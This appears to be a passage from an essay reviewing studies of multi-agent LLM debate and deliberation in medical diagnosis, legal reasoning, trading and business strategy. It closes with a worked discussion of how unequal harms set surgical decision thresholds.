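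An opponent that can examine the evidence may do much better than one that can only argue. *Dialectic-Med* (2026) describes a debate about medical images. A single agent scored 60.5 and 66.5 on two measures, and a debate in words alone raised these scores to 63.2 and 69.3. When the opponent also tested how the diagnosis depended on particular patches of the image, the scores reached 72.5 and 78.2.

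### Medical panels that cooperate

In Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), one model plays five doctors who must agree on each step. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one tracks the cost and one checks the output. The fifth, Dr. Challenger, is the sceptic, who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The doctors are not assigned opposing positions, and no separate judge evaluates their arguments.

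The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to request every further finding. OpenAI's o3 model working alone diagnosed 78.6 percent of cases correctly and ordered tests worth $7,850 per case. The panel, also running on o3, reached 81.9 percent at $4,735 per case. With o3, only the saving was statistically significant, but weaker models gained more accuracy from the same design.

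In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The single model pursued a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues credit improvements like this to Dr. Challenger and the doctor who ranks diseases, but their evidence comes from reading individual cases, which can't show how much either role contributes.

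Twenty-one physicians scored only 19.9 percent on the most recent 56 cases. They were generalists working on cases that would normally go to specialists, and they could not use search engines or other outside help. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the test could not measure false alarms, which in surgery mean unnecessary operations.

Councils of different models have produced some of the better results. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026), four models separately answered 100 written eye cases and ranked each other's anonymous answers, then a chair wrote the final answer. A council of leading models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, got 95.0 percent of diagnoses right, compared with an average of 90.8 percent for its members. The share of answers with potentially harmful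 advice fell from 22.5 to 10.0 percent. However, the comparison is with the average member, not the best one, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.

*ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) combines a cooperating team with an argument graph. A generator proposes a treatment, and a verifier asks standard questions about it, such as whether it has caused side effects. Each unsatisfactory answer leads to a new argument that attacks the old one, and a program then works out which treatments remain acceptable. On medical exam questions, GPT-4 scored 67.8 percent answering directly, 71.4 percent reasoning step by step, and 83.3 percent with the full system. The full system called the model many more times than either alternative and was not compared with a vote, so it is hard to say how much the graph contributed.

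Hong and colleagues tested the explanations by giving the record to another model and asking it to predict the decision. It predicted correctly 91 percent of the time with the full system and 73 percent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This shows that the decision can usually be inferred from the record, but not that a doctor could find a mistake in it. They also hoped that a graph in which no treatment was accepted would be a warning that the case was too hard for the model. They found a reasoning error in 63 percent of such cases and found no error in the other 37 percent. They did not count errors that occurred without this warning.

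The gains are less impressive in a broader comparison. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, agent systems scored 0.5 to 8.9 points higher than the best single models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Versions of one system used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as the model they were built on.

### Deciding which patients need a doctor

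A hospital might want to accept an answer when three agents agree and call a doctor when they don't. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026) show why the hospital should count the votes before the agents share their analyses. Their three agents took the roles of medical specialists, answered exam questions separately, read a joint summary of their analyses, and voted again. The models were Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

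On 1,272 American licensing questions, consultation raised the share of unanimous votes from 56–90 percent to 84–97 percent, depending on the model, but barely changed accuracy. Unanimous answers were right 81 to 94 percent of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, and 58 to 63 percent of the time when they had started with a two-to-one split. Someone who saw only the final votes could not tell whether the agents had initially disagreed.

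A lone agent with the right answer joined a wrong majority in 59 to 72 percent of cases, almost as often as a lone agent with a wrong answer switched. Agreement became less informative because dissenters switched whether or not they were right. When Nguyen Van and colleagues simulated a discussion in which only wrong dissenters switched, just as many votes became unanimous, but agreement stayed about as informative as it had been before the consultation.

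Suppose a hospital uses three Qwen3-32B agents and sends the 20 percent of questions on which they agree least to a doctor. The error rate on the remaining questions would be 10.2 percent if the hospital measured agreement by the agents' first votes and 15.5 percent if it used their later votes, compared with 16.7 percent if it sent no questions to a doctor. Agreement in the first votes doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the three agents agreed on a wrong answer before any discussion on 8.2 percent of all questions.

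### Law: reading the civil code

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, call their system legal multi-agent debate, but it is a peer discussion with neutral instructions, no assigned sides and no judge. Three agents with different expert roles read one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code and decided whether a statement about a legal situation followed from them. In one version they talked until they agreed, and in the other they voted after a fixed number of rounds. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over three years of questions, 264 in all.

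| Model | One answer | Vote among three separate answers | Discussion until agreement | Discussion, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Discussion improved two models' scores by up to eight points, didn't help the strongest model and made the weakest worse. The comparison with voting favors discussion more than it appears to. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, so a vote among three of them can correct few errors.

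The transcripts show that discussion can help or hurt. Under one legal article, nobody can cancel an agent's act on grounds of the agent's legal capacity, with an exception for certain guardians. The single model missed the exception in all three attempts, while the first AI agent in the discussion noticed it. On another question, all three AI agents were right in the first round. In the second, one objected that a phrase in the statement was missing from the article and changed to the wrong answer, and the other two followed. On average, adding agents raised accuracy slightly and adding rounds lowered it.

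Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending split votes to a human expert. For "mid-tier" models, they report about 70 percent accuracy when the vote was unanimous and 48 percent when it was split, which happened a quarter of the time. Those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 65 percent, so they can't describe the Qwen teams in the table. The recommendation is consistent with the medical results, but a law firm would have to measure the accuracy of unanimous and split votes on its own system.

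The test also covers only a narrow part of legal work. It supplied the relevant articles, the facts were undisputed, and every question had a yes-or-no answer. Many of the questions that every agent got wrong depended on legal knowledge outside the supplied text, which more discussion could not provide.

### Finance: better arguments without better returns

Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, tested whether better reasoning leads to better decisions by using investments, whose outcomes arrive on a known date. At the start of a quarter, agents running mainly on GPT-5-mini divided money among as many as 35 shares, using data from the quarter before. Each agent specialised in an area such as the state of the economy or price patterns. The agents proposed portfolios, criticised each other's and revised their own, and the final portfolio came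 from either a judge or a simple average. They had no opposing answers to defend, so this was closer to a team of critics than to an adversarial debate.

GPT-5 scored the agents' reasoning for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and sound causal claims. Over 210 simulated runs, this score had no meaningful correlation with total return (0.03) or with the Sharpe ratio (0.07), which measures return above a safe interest rate relative to how much returns vary. More demanding prompts raised the average reasoning score from 0.72 to 0.84 but did not consistently raise returns.

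The correlations are weaker evidence than 210 runs would normally provide, because the runs covered the same 35 market situations six times. Nearly all the reasoning scores were also close together, with an average of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.02. If the reasoning hardly varied, it could not explain much of the variation in returns. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat a high reasoning score as a substitute for a good outcome.

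Huang and colleagues suggest that some choices, such as keeping money in cash, are easy to defend without being the most profitable. In one five-round discussion, agents that had first proposed holding 10 to 50 percent in cash ended at 55 to 61 percent. "Wait and scan again" may be similarly easy to defend in a hospital, because it sounds prudent whatever the patient's condition.

The reported benefit of discouraging consensus comes from a rule that applied when two agents' portfolios became too similar after criticism. The program made the agents revise again and let them change their original portfolios by at most 10 percent. The Sharpe ratio rose by 0.14 on average (p = 0.028). Gentler requests to keep disagreeing had no measurable effect, and with a third agent the improvement shrank to 0.04, which could easily be chance. Because Huang and colleagues tried many variations, the 0.14 increase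 is only weak evidence that discouraging consensus helps.

There is still a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. When a team averages its forecasts, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose one agent expects a share to gain 2 percent, another expects 8, and it gains 4. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their average forecast of 5 has a squared error of 1, which is 10 minus the variance of 9. If both agents move to 5, the team's squared error stays at 1. If the first adopts the second's forecast of 8, it rises to 16. In the two-agent portfolios, the agent that studied price patterns often adopted the position of the agent that studied the economy.

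Whatever the rules, the portfolios beat an equal split among the available shares only 33 percent of the time. The simulation also left out trading costs, and the models may have memorized from their training data how some of the shares had performed.

### Business strategy: an informal contest

INSEAD Knowledge's *When Machines Argue* describes a demonstration by Hamza Mudassir, co-founder of a company that specialises in AI and digital models of businesses. Four models with different personalities discussed a problem, each told that the others were human. They argued but shared the goal of finding the best plan for the organisation.

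One team of models competed against MBA students to plan a brewery's turnaround. In 10 minutes it produced four times as much material as the students did in 45, including financial models and a supply-chain analysis that nobody had requested. A second team competed against experienced human-resources directors on a harassment case. It did about as well as the British director, but directors from Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Middle East raised points about local company culture that the models had missed.

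The account includes no scores and no description of who compared the answers or how. The amount of text is weak evidence of whether the brewery would recover, and the man reporting the success sells related technology. The harassment case is more informative because its result goes against his commercial interest.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

A system with a high average score can still make rare, severe errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built a test from 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated the harm and benefit of 4,249 possible actions. Depending on the system, AI advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. A debate between two recommendations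 could easily miss an omission that both share, because neither side would gain by mentioning it.

A correct diagnosis can still come with potentially harmful advice. In the eye study, a council of the best-known models got five of 100 diagnoses wrong, but ten of its answers were potentially harmful, so at least five of those ten had the right diagnosis. Rare errors may not appear in a test at all. If a system makes a fatal mistake with one patient in 200, there is about a 61 percent chance that a test of 100 patients will include no such mistake.

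A business plan may take years to produce results, and by then the company will probably have replaced the models that recommended it. A company such as a brewery can also try only one plan. A hospital learns sooner whether a patient recovered, but it can't observe what a different treatment would have done, as with the debate-trained policy for septic patients.

Some important facts are missing from the file. The surgeon may know that the only free operating theatre is about to receive a road accident patient, or that the night team has little experience with this operation. Two debaters with the same file could argue well and still not mention either fact. The hospital should let the surgeon add such facts before the last round, so both sides can respond.

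Responsibility also stays with a person. Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect physicians to review every output and answer for it, although models can't reliably signal when they are unsure. In their randomised study of 101 physicians, access to GPT-5.4 improved treatment plans, but the doctors often left out the AI's useful recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. An AI system's score therefore doesn't predict how well a doctor will do with it. Vasileiou and colleagues also warn that accuracy may not show whether people and AI decide better together than apart.

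### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy counts a missed dying bowel and an unnecessary operation as one error each. Let *p* be the probability that the bowel has lost its blood supply, *M* the harm of leaving such a bowel for a day, and *U* the harm of operating on a patient who didn't need it. Waiting has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and operating has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *U*. The surgeon should operate when

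*p* > *U* / (*U* + *M*)

| Harm of a missed case compared with an unnecessary operation | Operate when the probability is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 33% |
| Four times as bad | 20% |
| Nine times as bad | 10% |

Suppose that a missed case is normally four times as bad as an unnecessary operation, but the patient takes a blood thinner that doubles the harm of an unnecessary operation. The ratio falls to two, and the threshold for surgery rises from a 20 to a 33 percent chance of a dying bowel. If his chance is 25 percent, he should then wait. If the pharmacy finds a drug that reverses the blood thinner and removes the extra risk, he should have surgery, even though his chance of a dying bowel is still 25 percent.

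A majority vote can hide a risk high enough to justify surgery. If three agents each estimate a 30 percent chance that the bowel has lost its blood supply, all three will answer "no" when asked whether it has. With a threshold of 20 percent for operating, their estimates favor surgery despite the unanimous "no". An argument graph that recommends surgery at a strength of 0.5 has a similar fault, because it treats an unnecessary operation and a missed case as equally bad.

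A more accurate system can cause more harm than a less accurate one. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 have a dying bowel, and an unnecessary operation counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as four. A system that misses six cases and recommends two unnecessary operations is 92 percent accurate and causes 26 units of harm (6 × 4 + 2). A second system that misses one case and recommends 14 unnecessary operations is only 85 percent accurate but causes 18 units (4 + 14).

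Unequal harms are another reason to ask the debaters about the blood supply rather than which choice is better. The surgeon can then weigh the harms herself, with the patient if he is able. "Surgery tonight is 75 percent likely to be better" combines a medical estimate with a judgement about which harm is worse, and she can't tell how much of each went into it. A debate is most likely to be worth her time when the estimate is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 20 percent, an estimate of 50 percent leaves a clear choice even though it sounds very uncertain, but at 22 percent a single wrong finding could change the decision.

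She may also have a better option than the two the debaters are defending. If the probability of a dying bowel is 30 percent and the harms are the same as before, operating now has an expected harm of 0.7 units and waiting a day has 1.2. Suppose a repeat scan could settle the question in two hours, and the delay would do half a unit of harm to a patient with a dying bowel. The expected harm would be 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 units. A real scan would be less conclusive, but even a considerably less reliable one could have a lower expected harm than either alternative. The hospital should let either debater propose such a test, even if that debater has to give up its assigned answer.
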